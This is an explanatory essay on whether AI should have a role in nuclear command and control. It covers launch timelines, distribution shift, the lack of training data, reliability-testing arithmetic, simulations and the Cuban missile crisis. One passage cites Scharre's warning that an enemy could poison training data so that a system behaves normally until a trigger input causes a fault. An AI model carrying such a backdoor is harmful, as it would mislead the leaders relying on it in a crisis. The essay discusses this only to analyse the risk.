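# Nuclear launch decisions, slow human deliberation and the lack of training data for AI

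## How much time a nuclear launch decision allows

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders to its nuclear forces. As artificial intelligence (AI) has improved, officials and analysts have begun to debate how much of this work machines should do, and especially whether AI should have any part in a decision to launch.

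Opponents of using AI in nuclear launch decisions tend to give two reasons. One is that every nuclear crisis is new, so an AI would have no relevant precedents to learn from and nobody could test it properly beforehand. The other is that the slowness of human deliberation and diplomacy has prevented nuclear war, and a faster process would remove that protection. Both reasons depend on how long leaders have to decide, which can be a few minutes or several days.

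### The American warning process

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space that inform the president and transmit the order. Senior officers may advise against a strike, but neither they nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's account of launch authority.

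*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a detailed public timeline for a scenario in which Russia launches a missile attack and the United States begins to retaliate before the warheads arrive. The real procedures are secret, so these times are one expert's reconstruction.

| Minutes after Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of the rising missiles |
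| 4 | Early-warning teams report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, officers alert the president and connect the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options and recommends a response |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight; the teams confirm the attack |
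| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives the Pentagon war room the chosen option and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The war room sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Missile, submarine and bomber crews check that the order is genuine; missile crews set targets and unlock the weapons |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode on American territory |
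| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |

Early warning means detecting launches and judging whether they are an attack. Satellites must first detect a ballistic missile by the heat of its engines, which burn for only four to seven minutes. Radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain detect it later by bouncing radio waves off it. American procedure requires both kinds of evidence before anyone treats an attack as confirmed, because something that fools a heat sensor, such as solar glare, is unlikely to fool a radar at the same moment. This rule is called "dual phenomenology". On Blair's schedule, though, the president hears the options at about minute nine, when radar evidence may not yet be available, so the first briefing could be based on satellite data alone.

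There is a trade-off between speed and reliability throughout this stage. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, Hayes (2026) examines a partly censored 2011 Strategic Command manual that his institute obtained under freedom-of-information law. The manual divides warning into detection (picking a launch out of the background), discrimination (working out whether it threatens anyone who matters to the United States) and notification (telling the command centres). According to the manual, operators can adjust how readily the system reports, but cannot eliminate false reports. Commanders have chosen faster warning of short-range missiles in a regional war and accept more false reports as a result. They want almost no false reports of an attack on the United States, so they accept slower warning.

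People do much of the work of assessing a warning. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, describes analysts who interpret the sensor data and consider the international situation to judge how likely the warning is to be accurate. Officers then discuss the evidence in a telephone or video conference, and many of these conferences end without the president joining. The conferences follow scripts and escalate if the evidence grows stronger. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, distinguishes early sessions that assess the data, a missile attack conference that also considers how to respond, and a final conference that oversees the transmission of orders.

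The president may get little advice before deciding whether to launch. Blair lists about a dozen senior figures who could join the call, including the secretaries of defense and state, but in exercises and real events they have sometimes failed to connect in time. Those who do connect listen in silence unless the president asks for their views.

A military aide who stays near the president carries the emergency satchel, or "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president can choose one of them or ask Strategic Command for a different plan, though a window of minutes would hardly leave time for that. The launch order is about half the length of a tweet, by Blair's description, and contains the chosen option, the launch time and the unlock and authentication codes that crews need. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

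### Flight times and the minutes left over

Missiles from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that time, according to the Congressional Research Service. The president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide, according to some analysts the Service cites, or seven minutes in Blair's timeline.

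Those seven minutes are what remains between two stages of about ten minutes each. The first covers detection, assessment and the first briefing, and the second covers sending the order, checking it and launching the last missiles. There is almost no slack, because if the president took five minutes longer, the first American missiles would leave their silos just as the first Russian warheads arrived. The time needed to launch after the president decides has not obviously become shorter over the decades. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, cites a 1975 RAND report that put the time from the president's decision to missiles at high altitude at about seven minutes.

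A missile launched from a submarine close offshore could land at about minute 15, before the president gives the order at minute 17 in Blair's timeline. Such a missile might be aimed at Washington, and Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat in terms of decision time. Newer weapons such as hypersonic gliders may cut warning time further.

### Why launch under attack creates the hurry

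A president has to answer an attack within half an hour only to keep open the option of launch under attack, which means firing nuclear missiles after warning of an attack but before the incoming warheads land. The National Security Archive's documents show that this option entered American war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Sources define the term differently. Hays reserves it for a response after the first explosions, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, gives the more common meaning of a launch before the warheads hit.

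The option exists mainly to protect land-based missiles. A submarine on patrol is very hard to find, and bombers can take off and wait, but an accurate warhead may destroy a missile in its silo unless it is launched first. Chambers and colleagues therefore expect the pressure to "use or lose" to apply mainly to silo-based missiles. Blair's table supports this, since the submarines in it start firing only after Russian warheads have begun to land. A president willing to retaliate only from submarines would not need to meet the deadline, as long as the order could still reach them.

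A second source of haste is the fear of losing the means to give orders, which could push a president to give them early even if the submarines are safe. Winnefeld (2019) argues in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* that even a small strike could threaten the command system, and that it would be very difficult to get a usable decision from a successor if the president died before acting. Winnefeld is a former commander of NORAD, the American and Canadian organisation that warns of attacks on North America.

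Analysts disagree about how strongly a president would feel this pressure. Chambers and colleagues describe a process that loops between assessing the situation and weighing options, and they object to the common portrayal of it as running straight from alarm to launch. In their account, a nuclear strike is one possible outcome and not the default. They add that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch under attack for deterrence. They think the pressure would be high only in a massive strike on American nuclear forces that looked likely to succeed, a scenario they consider extremely unlikely.

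Winnefeld, who has watched many exercises, is less comfortable. He thinks a president would very likely be uncertain in the vital minutes, which could lead to disaster through either a launch in response to a false alarm or a failure to respond to a real attack. The two accounts are compatible on the facts, since a president may always decline to fire but still has limited time to decide. Chambers and colleagues want to keep the option to launch quickly because an enemy who knows about it cannot count on destroying the missiles in their silos. That benefit depends on the same readiness for a quick decision that worries Winnefeld.

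Other nuclear states have made different arrangements, and less is publicly known about them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the Soviet Union also feared a disarming attack by the United States. Russia reportedly uses an automated retaliation system, the "Dead Hand". China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, a promise the United States has never made. For decades China also kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which left little scope for a launch within minutes. In recent years, the US Defense Department's annual reports on China's military have described a move towards launch on warning.

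### Minutes or days

Most of the choices that could lead to nuclear war allow more than seven minutes. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), an essay by a retired Air Force general, contrasts launch on warning, where leaders may have only minutes, with other scenarios in which they may have days or weeks.

In a warning decision, leaders have minutes to choose how to respond to a report of incoming missiles. In a crisis decision, they have hours or days to choose how far to escalate or give way in a confrontation between nuclear-armed states.

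Chambers and colleagues describe a crisis they consider more likely than a massive surprise attack. An enemy in a regional war uses a nuclear weapon against American forces or an ally, hoping that the United States will back down or argue with its allies until it is too late. The president would feel some urgency, because the enemy might strike again, its troops might dig in and the alliance might weaken. But no option would disappear at a particular minute. The National Security Council could meet repeatedly, allies could give their views, and planners could design responses for the situation instead of choosing from the prepared book of options.

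In a crisis, leaders can usually take more time if they want it, to hold meetings, send messages to the other government and reconsider. After a missile warning, they have very little. The president can try to use the few minutes better, or can let the deadline pass and accept that some silos may be lost. Evidence that patience helped in a two-week confrontation therefore does not show that it would help, or even be possible, in a seven-minute decision. The claimed benefits of AI also depend on how much time is available. Saving two minutes in processing satellite data could matter a great deal after a warning but hardly at all in a dispute that lasts several days.

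The boundary is not exact. Intelligence that an enemy is preparing to fire might be ambiguous, and it might leave minutes or hours to decide. Analysts also take the international situation into account, so the same signal will look more like an attack during a crisis than on a quiet day. Leaders who let a crisis worsen therefore make any later warning harder to dismiss.

### What AI would be doing

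Mishra and Reiner (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that nuclear systems have used automation for decades. Much of it follows rules that engineers wrote. Missile early-warning systems, for instance, use rules to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators to check. Planners have tended to prefer such programs because the same input always gives the same output and an inspector can trace why.

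In machine learning, engineers train a program on examples instead of writing rules for it. To build a program that tells missile launches from other sources of heat, for instance, they might collect many sensor recordings and label each one "launch" or "not a launch". These labeled recordings are the training data. The program contains many adjustable values, and at first its answers are little better than guesses. For each recording, a training procedure compares the program's answer with the label and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the program sorts most of the examples correctly. The engineers then test it on recordings that they held back. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, acquires its abilities in a broadly similar way from very large amounts of text, mostly by learning to predict the next word.

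A good test score is evidence about cases that resemble the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained and tested on and those that arise in use. A new type of missile, a new satellite or an enemy trying to look harmless could cause it. The system will normally still return an answer, often with no sign that anything is wrong. Mishra and Reiner note that specialised AI often needs retraining when its environment changes. Retraining requires someone to notice the change and have fresh examples. For a system that advised on crises, those examples would have to come from earlier confrontations, exercises or simulations.

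Few people propose letting an AI choose whether to launch. In the near term, AI is more likely to provide decision support by sorting data, assessing threats or proposing options for a person who decides. NORAD already has a tool, Pathfinder, that combines data from more than 300 sensors, previously held in separate systems, into one picture. Shanahan nevertheless wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. He seems to define "AI" and "NC3" differently from Mishra and Reiner. A tool that makes sensor data clearer for warning officers is not formally part of the launch decision, but it still influences what the president hears at minute nine.

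Governments that promise to keep people in charge usually speak of a human "in the loop", meaning that a system cannot act until a person authorises it. A person "on the loop" watches a system that acts by itself and can only interrupt it. If the person hesitates, loses the connection or dies, an in-the-loop system does nothing, while an on-the-loop system goes ahead. In both cases the person may depend on a machine for the facts, so neither term describes how well that person can judge.

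Some people would keep AI out of launch decisions entirely, either because it lacks precedents to learn from or because they value slow human deliberation. Shanahan sees other nuclear uses for AI but also insists that people make the decision to launch. Others want AI to give leaders more time, and Hays thinks a well-built system could make warning data clearer, giving more people longer to confer. A more radical proposal is to automate retaliation so that an enemy could not escape it by striking quickly or killing the president. Critics of launch under attack want to remove the deadline by replacing the reliance on fast launch with a response that can wait until the attack is certain.

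## The argument that there is nothing to train an AI on

In January 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, held a debate on whether the United States should rely more on AI to improve decision-making in its NC3 systems. Paul Scharre, executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security, argued against this. According to the transcript, CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), he asked, "What is the training data set that we would use for nuclear war?" and added that, thankfully, there isn't one.

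Scharre argued that a nuclear crisis would take an AI system outside the range of its training data just when leaders most needed it, a problem called distribution shift. He worried especially about a system that seemed reliable in peacetime, because officers would learn to trust it before it failed. He compared such a system to self-driving cars, which drove well in some settings and then, without warning, hit parked cars and concrete barriers. His opponent, Sarah Mineiro, argued that AI could give leaders more time, but she agreed that real data on the use of nuclear weapons is lacking.

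The only experience of nuclear attacks dates from 1945. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* noted that propeller-driven aircraft had to drop the bombs. Only the United States had nuclear weapons then, so those attacks don't show how a nuclear-armed enemy would respond.

In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the London institute Chatham House, Messmer (2025) argues that developers would have to use data from other kinds of crisis because little exists from nuclear ones. The resulting system, she argues, would be more likely to miss or misread signals in a nuclear crisis. She sees the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to showing that AI is safe for nuclear decisions. For example, a program might learn from thousands of ordinary days how often an enemy moves its bombers or sends its submarines to sea. In a crisis both sides may do these things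 as a precaution, and the program would have few examples to help it distinguish precaution from preparation for an attack. Messmer adds that the meaning of such signals depends on the history and strategic culture of the states involved. She still thinks AI could reduce risk in early warning if it gave leaders more time to decide.

Data from other wars may not help much either. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no two wars are the same, and that records of fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan are poor guides to today's conflicts. The article cites this lack of data as one of several reasons for its prediction that governments probably won't hand nuclear decisions to machines.

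Scharre does not oppose every nuclear use of AI. In 2024 he and his colleague Michael Depp wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, published in War on the Rocks, that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning. Their main objections were that machines often lack an understanding of context and that people trust them too much. When the magazine asked them to revisit the article two years later, Scharre and Depp (2026) reported in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI had lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They also welcomed China's agreement with the United States in November 2024 that humans must control nuclear weapons, but said that much work remained. The dispute is therefore mostly about which uses to allow in the future, and the argument from missing data is much stronger for some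 uses than for others.

### The argument in steps

The argument can be set out like this:

1. People can rely on a machine-learning system only in situations that resemble its training data.
2. Nobody has fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides, and the few nuclear crises differed greatly from peacetime and from one another.
3. A future nuclear crisis would therefore not resemble anything in the training data.
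4. Nuclear decisions leave almost no room for error.
5. So leaders should not rely on AI for these decisions, or for information that shapes them.

Two crises may resemble each other in some ways and differ in others, and whether the differences matter depends on the job the AI has to do. The heat from a missile's engine is the same whatever the motive for firing it. A program that detects heat can therefore learn from a routine test flight, but one that has to infer the motive cannot learn much from it.

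The lack of precedents might also mean that engineers can't train the system, that they can't test it, or that it gives no sign when it fails. People who make the argument often treat these as one problem, but each can occur without the others.

A program that sorts sensor readings into "attack" and "no attack" normally needs examples of both, so the lack of real attacks is a serious obstacle to training it. It is less of an obstacle for an LLM, whose training text already includes writing about diplomacy, strategy and past crises. Developers can train such a model, and it will answer questions about a crisis that has never happened, though its answers may be poor.

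The testing problem would exist even without machine learning. Engineers could write a crisis adviser entirely as rules, with no training data, and still have no real nuclear wars to test it on. An AI adviser might also give excellent advice, but no one could show beforehand that it would.

Silent failure matters because it limits what people can do about the other two problems. Officers could work with a system that often failed if it reliably flagged doubtful cases, since they could ignore its output in those cases. Engineers can add a check that flags inputs that look different from the training data. But the check would miss an important change that doesn't appear in the input. For example, a coup in the enemy's capital could change the meaning of a missile launch without changing the infrared image.

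In War on the Rocks, Depp and Scharre raise the possibility of using two AI systems with different algorithms and training data, much as American warning officers require both satellite and radar evidence. If the systems disagreed, that would be a warning sign. This would probably help, though by less than one might expect. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, describe a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which separate teams wrote programs to the same requirements. Each program was extremely reliable, but two or more of them failed on the same test much more often than the researchers expected. A later analysis of the same data found that a majority vote among three programs still improved reliability by a factor of five to nine on average. Two AI systems might do worse than that in a nuclear crisis, because neither would have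 been trained on data from a nuclear war, and both could be wrong in the same way.

An enemy could also deliberately cause a silent failure. Scharre warned in the CSIS debate that someone could tamper with the training data so that a system behaved normally until a particular input triggered the fault. Ordinary testing would probably miss the fault because the testers would not know which input to try.

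### Data for different tasks

CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), a report from an American defence research organisation, lists shortcomings in training data and a poor match between AI tools and their tasks as separate ways AI could raise nuclear risk. But the two are connected, because the same data may be ample for one task and almost useless for another.

| Task | Possible sources of examples | Can anyone check the answer? |
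|---|---|---|
| Detecting a missile launch by its heat | Missile tests, space launches, missiles fired in conventional wars | Yes, usually soon afterwards |
| Working out a missile's path | Satellite and radar records of the same flights | Yes, from where the missile comes down |
| Recognising a mobile launcher in a picture | Satellite and drone images that analysts have labelled | Usually |
| Judging whether a group of launches is a nuclear attack | False alarms, tests and exercises, but no real attacks | Only when the answer is "no attack" |
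| Predicting a surprise attack | A small number of conventional surprise attacks | Only if the attack takes place |
| Judging what an enemy leader intends | Speeches, intelligence reports and the history of past crises | Rarely, and historians may disagree |

Missile tests are a good source of training data for the first two tasks. Nuclear states regularly fire missiles without nuclear warheads, and each flight provides data on the heat of the exhaust, how long the engines burned and the missile's path. Wars add more examples. Iran fired thousands of drones and missiles in its 2026 war with the United States and Israel, according to AI Frontiers. Engineers also know the physics of missile flight, so they can calculate a new missile's expected path instead of relying only on recordings.

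Even this data has gaps. Nobody has recorded hundreds of long-range missiles rising at once, with decoys and jamming, while nuclear explosions disturb the radars. A program that detects single launches very well might still miscount in a large attack. But engineers can at least identify what is missing and reasonably estimate how it would affect the sensors.

It is much harder to get data on what an enemy intends. A detector could learn from many pictures of missiles being fuelled, for instance, but the pictures would not show whether the owner planned an attack, an exercise or a bluff. Depp and Scharre use this example to argue that the wording of the program's output matters. If the program reports "fueling", it describes what it detected, and an analyst may look for more information. If it reports "preparing to launch", it adds a conclusion about purpose that may be wrong. The program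 and its training pictures could be identical in both cases, but the second label would give the program a task for which there is very little data.

Scharre makes a similar distinction. He told the CSIS audience that computer vision is a sensible way to identify and track mobile missile launchers. He also supports automated take-off and landing, because pilots land the same way in peace and war and engineers can test the system in peacetime. But he thinks using AI to predict a surprise attack would be a terrible idea, because the data does not exist and the right answer depends heavily on context.

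In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin considers AI less risky when people can compare its output with a clear "ground truth", meaning an independent way to find out the right answer. Without one, he says, nobody can recognise a bad output. He therefore thinks AI is better suited to problems with measurable results, such as planning a flight path, than to judging intent or recommending what a commander should do.

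A long record of success may therefore mean very little. There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so a program that output "no attack" for every input would have been right every day since early warning began, but it would be useless because it would miss any real attack. Decades of sensor data can show how often a system raises a false alarm, at least in peacetime, but not how often it would miss a real attack.

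### How many crises a test would need

Suppose an AI adviser has a fixed but unknown probability, p, of giving a disastrously wrong answer in a crisis, and that each crisis is an independent trial. The chance that it gets through n crises without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. A clean record over n crises makes any higher rate implausible, because at that rate the record would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of occurring.

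If the adviser handled twenty real nuclear crises without a failure, the evidence would still be compatible with a failure rate as high as 14 per cent, or about one crisis in seven. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the adviser would need about 3,000 crises without a failure. At one crisis every four years, that would take 12,000 years.

This reasoning comes from research on safety-critical software, meaning programs whose failure could kill people. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, uses the same formula to calculate the chance of at least one failure in n inputs. The paper mainly covers systems such as aircraft controls, but it also mentions the arming of nuclear warheads. It gives the example of a program that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission.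 If engineers tested one copy of the system, they would wait more than a million years on average to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

An international safety standard, IEC 61508, contains similar numbers. An annex that Daniels and Tudor reproduce lists how many "demands", or occasions when it has to act, a system should have handled without a failure. For a system that may fail on between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 demands, the number is 3,000 for 95 per cent confidence and 4,600 for 99 per cent. Counting demands makes more sense for a crisis adviser than counting hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend counting demands for equipment that acts only when something else goes wrong, such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system.

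A computer could run through 3,000 written scenarios in a day, and Butler and Finelli find that testing can be fast enough for a system that is rarely used. If the system receives only one input a month in normal use, and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they could reach the one-in-a-billion target in about sixteen days. A crisis adviser would receive inputs even less often, so computing time is not the main difficulty. But testers also have to know whether each answer was right, as Butler and Finelli point out, and for a nuclear crisis this means knowing how the enemy would have reacted to advice that nobody followed.

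The scenarios also need to be statistically representative of real crises. Littlewood and Strigini set this condition for any such test in 1993, and added that engineers had no way to test a program in one environment and use the results to predict how reliable it would be in another. Their point fits Messmer's worry about peacetime and crisis data quite well. The condition also means that 3,000 versions of the Cuban missile crisis with small changes would not count as 3,000 independent crises.

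Daniels and Tudor object to the statistical method itself, arguing that it is usually wrong to assume that software has a constant probability of failure. They imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run perfectly for 35,040 hours and then fail the next day. They add that any change to the program restarts the count, unless the engineers can show that the change makes no difference. This would be a serious problem for AI developers, who may replace or retrain a model so many times between one nuclear crisis and the next that no single version would build up a meaningful record.

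These objections further weaken the case for an untested crisis adviser, since 3/n is the result under favourable assumptions. But they still leave room for testing some parts of the warning system. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that tests can place an upper limit on the rate of dangerous failures, but says that in practice this limit is too high for critical systems such as those in aircraft. A program that detects single missile launches could be tested on thousands of recorded flights with known answers, which would be enough to support a modest claim about its reliability.

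Engineers can also gain confidence in ordinary software by reading the code, checking the design and sometimes proving that the program meets its specification. This is much harder with machine learning. Lin explains that what the system has learned is contained in a vast set of numbers that people generally cannot turn into understandable rules. Scharre said that an AI whose workings people could truly understand would be a "gamechanger", but in January 2025 he thought it was a long way off. Until then, people have to rely more heavily on tests, and real nuclear crises cannot provide enough of them.

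Developers can put self-driving cars on real roads, in the same conditions in which customers will use them, and learn from the accidents. Scharre doubts that anyone could have made the cars safe without some accidents. He also notes that human drivers set a low standard for the cars to meet, with about 30,000 deaths a year on American roads. Nobody could accept learning from accidents in this way in nuclear command and control.

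The same arithmetic applies to people, though. If national leaders have come through twenty nuclear crises without a nuclear war, their record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent per crisis. A lack of test cases is therefore not enough, by itself, to show that people would do better than AI, although this doesn't make AI any safer.

### Is every crisis new?

Some versions of the argument go further and treat each nuclear crisis as new by definition. Every case is new in that sense, including each scan a radiologist reads and each journey a driver makes. Radiologists and drivers can still do their work because new cases share the features that matter with earlier ones.

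Nuclear crises have features in common too. Leaders are unsure what the other side wants, fear an attack on their own forces, and make threats that they may not want to carry out. If nothing recurred, a president would learn nothing from studying the Cuban missile crisis. Scharre's own example of good human judgment depends on things that recur. In 1983, a Soviet officer disbelieved a report of five incoming American missiles, partly because he expected a real surprise attack to involve many more and partly because he knew that new technology often breaks. He had never seen a nuclear attack, but he could use general knowledge from other situations.

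A better version of the argument is that there are very few crises and they differ in too many ways. Suppose researchers describe twenty crises by the number of warheads on each side, the personalities of the leaders, the distance to the disputed territory and so on. A formula with twenty adjustable weights can normally fit all twenty outcomes exactly, even if none of those features had anything to do with what happened, so a perfect fit would not show that the formula could predict the next crisis. Researchers with thousands of cases could hold some back to test the formula, but twenty cases allow only a very rough test.

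None of these crises ended in nuclear war, so a program cannot learn from them what distinguishes a crisis that does. It might learn something about which threats made the other side give way. But if a threat worked in one crisis and had a one-in-five chance of starting a war, the record would show only the success. Lin's warning that machine learning finds correlations and not causes matters especially here, because a leader needs to know what a particular choice would cause.

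Some parts of a crisis are also more novel than others. The missiles and radars may be familiar while the political situation is not, or a familiar dispute may involve a new weapon. An AI system might therefore be reliable on some questions and unreliable on others in the same crisis.

### Can simulations supply the missing data?

People who see a role for AI often reply that simulations and war games can provide the experience that history does not. Mineiro, for example, suggested in the CSIS debate that AI could help the military with modelling, planning and exercises. She mentioned the supercomputers that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, already uses to model the effects of nuclear weapons. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, an article for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) thinks the dangers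 of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. Peters still wants the US defence department to use LLMs to understand how a conflict might escalate. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, likewise argues that AI is mainly valuable for helping people think about escalation and bargaining. It builds on research in which LLMs played through simulated nuclear crises.

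To train an AI with simulated crises, developers would first write a model of the situation, with rules for what each side can see, which actions are possible and how the other side responds. They would then run the model many times, let the AI try different actions and adjust the AI to favour those that led to better results. This could produce far more than 3,000 crises, including nuclear wars, with every outcome recorded.

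A simulation's designers have to decide how the simulated enemy behaves. If they believe that an enemy will usually back down after a single limited nuclear strike, limited strikes will tend to work in the simulation, and the AI will learn to recommend them. It will then do very well when tested on another thousand crises from the same simulation. That result would confirm that the AI learned the designers' assumption, but it would give no evidence that a real enemy would back down, since, as Lin puts it, machine learning cannot generate new facts from nothing.

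A simulation of a missile's flight contains assumptions too, but engineers can compare it with real flights and correct it. Computer models of nuclear explosions also draw on real data, from the more than a thousand nuclear tests the United States carried out before it stopped in 1992. There are no similar results for correcting a model of how the leaders of two nuclear states behave when one has just attacked the other.

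Designers can reduce their dependence on any one theory by simulating many kinds of enemy: cautious, reckless, badly informed or unable to control their own forces. An AI that gave sensible advice against all of them would be more convincing than one exposed to only one type. But the designers would still have to decide which types to include and how likely each was. War games with human players are an improvement because they include some real human behaviour. The players know that nobody will die, though, and the organisers usually write the scenario and decide which moves are possible.

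Simulated failures are more informative than simulated successes. If an AI recommends a nuclear strike in a simulation because of a misspelled place name, its developers have found a real fault, even if the rest of the scenario is unrealistic. They learn much less from a thousand simulations in which it gives good advice, because the real crisis may differ from all of them in some way that matters.

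Simulations are also easier to defend as a planning aid than as proof that a system is ready for a crisis. Lin considers AI less risky when people have enough time to review its output. Planners who study a simulated crisis months in advance can question the assumptions, change them and see whether the result still holds. A president who receives a recommendation from the same model nine minutes after a missile warning would have no time to do any of this.

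## The argument that slow human deliberation prevents nuclear war

The other common argument for keeping AI out of launch decisions is that slow human deliberation prevents nuclear war. Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College in Kansas, gives a recent version in "Salvific User Error: A Classical Take on AI and Nuclear Deterrence", published in IISS's *Survival* 68.2 (April-May 2026). The "user error" is a person's failure to do what the procedure requires. According to RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, Orlando thinks that such failures have prevented nuclear war. Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate. He names time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation as key parts of it, and he thinks all three depend on people. In his view, human doubt, fear and caution help to keep deterrence stable. He would let AI analyse data and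 intelligence, but not decide on a launch.

This argument combines two claims, that people should decide and that they should decide slowly. The two claims are separate, since engineers could program an AI to wait a week before recommending anything, and a president can order a strike in under a minute. The Soviet officer who disbelieved a missile warning in 1983 had only minutes, so his case supports the first claim much better than the second. Crises in which leaders had days are better evidence of whether slowness itself helps.

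### What leaders can do with more time

A leader with several days can collect new intelligence, which may show that the first report was wrong or incomplete. Advisers can look for faults in the first plan. People who disagree have time to object or refuse to take part. The two governments can exchange messages and offers, and each can see how the other reacts.

More time may also help people think better. Texas National Security Review (2025) summarises the work of the political scientist Rose McDermott, who warns that common biases in judgment could undermine deterrence, especially under time pressure. She uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, analytic thinking.

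AI could supply some of these benefits faster. It might list a plan's weaknesses in seconds. But it could not make an enemy government change its mind sooner, or show how that government would respond to an offer nobody had made yet. Faster computing is therefore less able to replace the exchange of offers than any other part of deliberation.

Orlando draws on Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling. The historian Francis Gavin ranks them and Albert Wohlstetter as the three most important early thinkers about nuclear weapons (*Understanding Schelling's Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin*, Texas National Security Review, 2026). Brodie argued in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) that the United States first had to make sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country that is confident it can retaliate has less reason to act before it is sure what is happening.

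Schelling, an economist, explained how a fear of striking too late could start a war that neither side wanted. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he imagines a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and knows the other is thinking the same way.

Suppose a nuclear state would lose F in a war if it struck first and a larger amount, S, if its enemy did. If its leader believes that the enemy will attack with probability p, the expected loss from waiting is p × S, while the loss from striking is certain to be F. A leader who cared only about these losses would strike if p were greater than F/S. If S is twice F, this threshold is 50 per cent. If most of the country's forces would survive an attack, so that S is only 5 per cent larger than F, the threshold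 rises to about 95 per cent.

More time can let the leader correct a mistaken estimate of p, but it can also let the enemy see the country preparing and raise its own estimate. Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence* (1966) describes nuclear crises as contests in risk-taking, in which each side pressures the other by letting the risk grow that the situation will get out of hand. Every extra day of such a contest is dangerous, and that danger helps persuade the two sides to settle. Schelling's work therefore supports slow decisions but does not imply that long confrontations are safe.

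### From an air strike to a blockade

People who defend human control often cite the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. An opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2025), for example, argues that President Kennedy averted nuclear war through restraint, guided by his advisers and his own judgment. Kennedy secretly recorded many of the discussions, so historians can follow how the advice changed from day to day.

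On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy and his advisers met late in the morning of 16 October. The transcript in the CIA's *Off-the-Record Meeting on Cuba* (1962) begins with an intelligence officer's report of a launch site for medium-range missiles and two new military camps. The discussion soon turned to how large an air strike should be and whether an invasion should follow. Before the meeting ended, Kennedy said the United States was certainly going to take out the missiles.

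The history website Alpha History reproduces a conversation from the same day in which General Marshall Carter of the CIA said the missiles could be operational within two weeks. Kennedy therefore had a deadline, but he still had days to decide. That evening Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, suggested a naval blockade as a middle course between diplomacy and an attack.

On Wednesday Kennedy kept to his public schedule to hide that anything was wrong, and his advisers argued without him. George Ball, a senior State Department official, objected to attacking without warning, and others compared such an attack to Japan's at Pearl Harbor in 1941. New photographs on Thursday showed sites for longer-range missiles, which strengthened the case for force. But late that night Kennedy dictated a note saying that opinion had moved from an air strike towards a blockade.

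On Friday, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, pressed Kennedy for an air strike. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, also returned to that option. The advisers then split into two groups, one for each course. Each group wrote a detailed plan, including what the president would announce, and then criticised the other group's paper.

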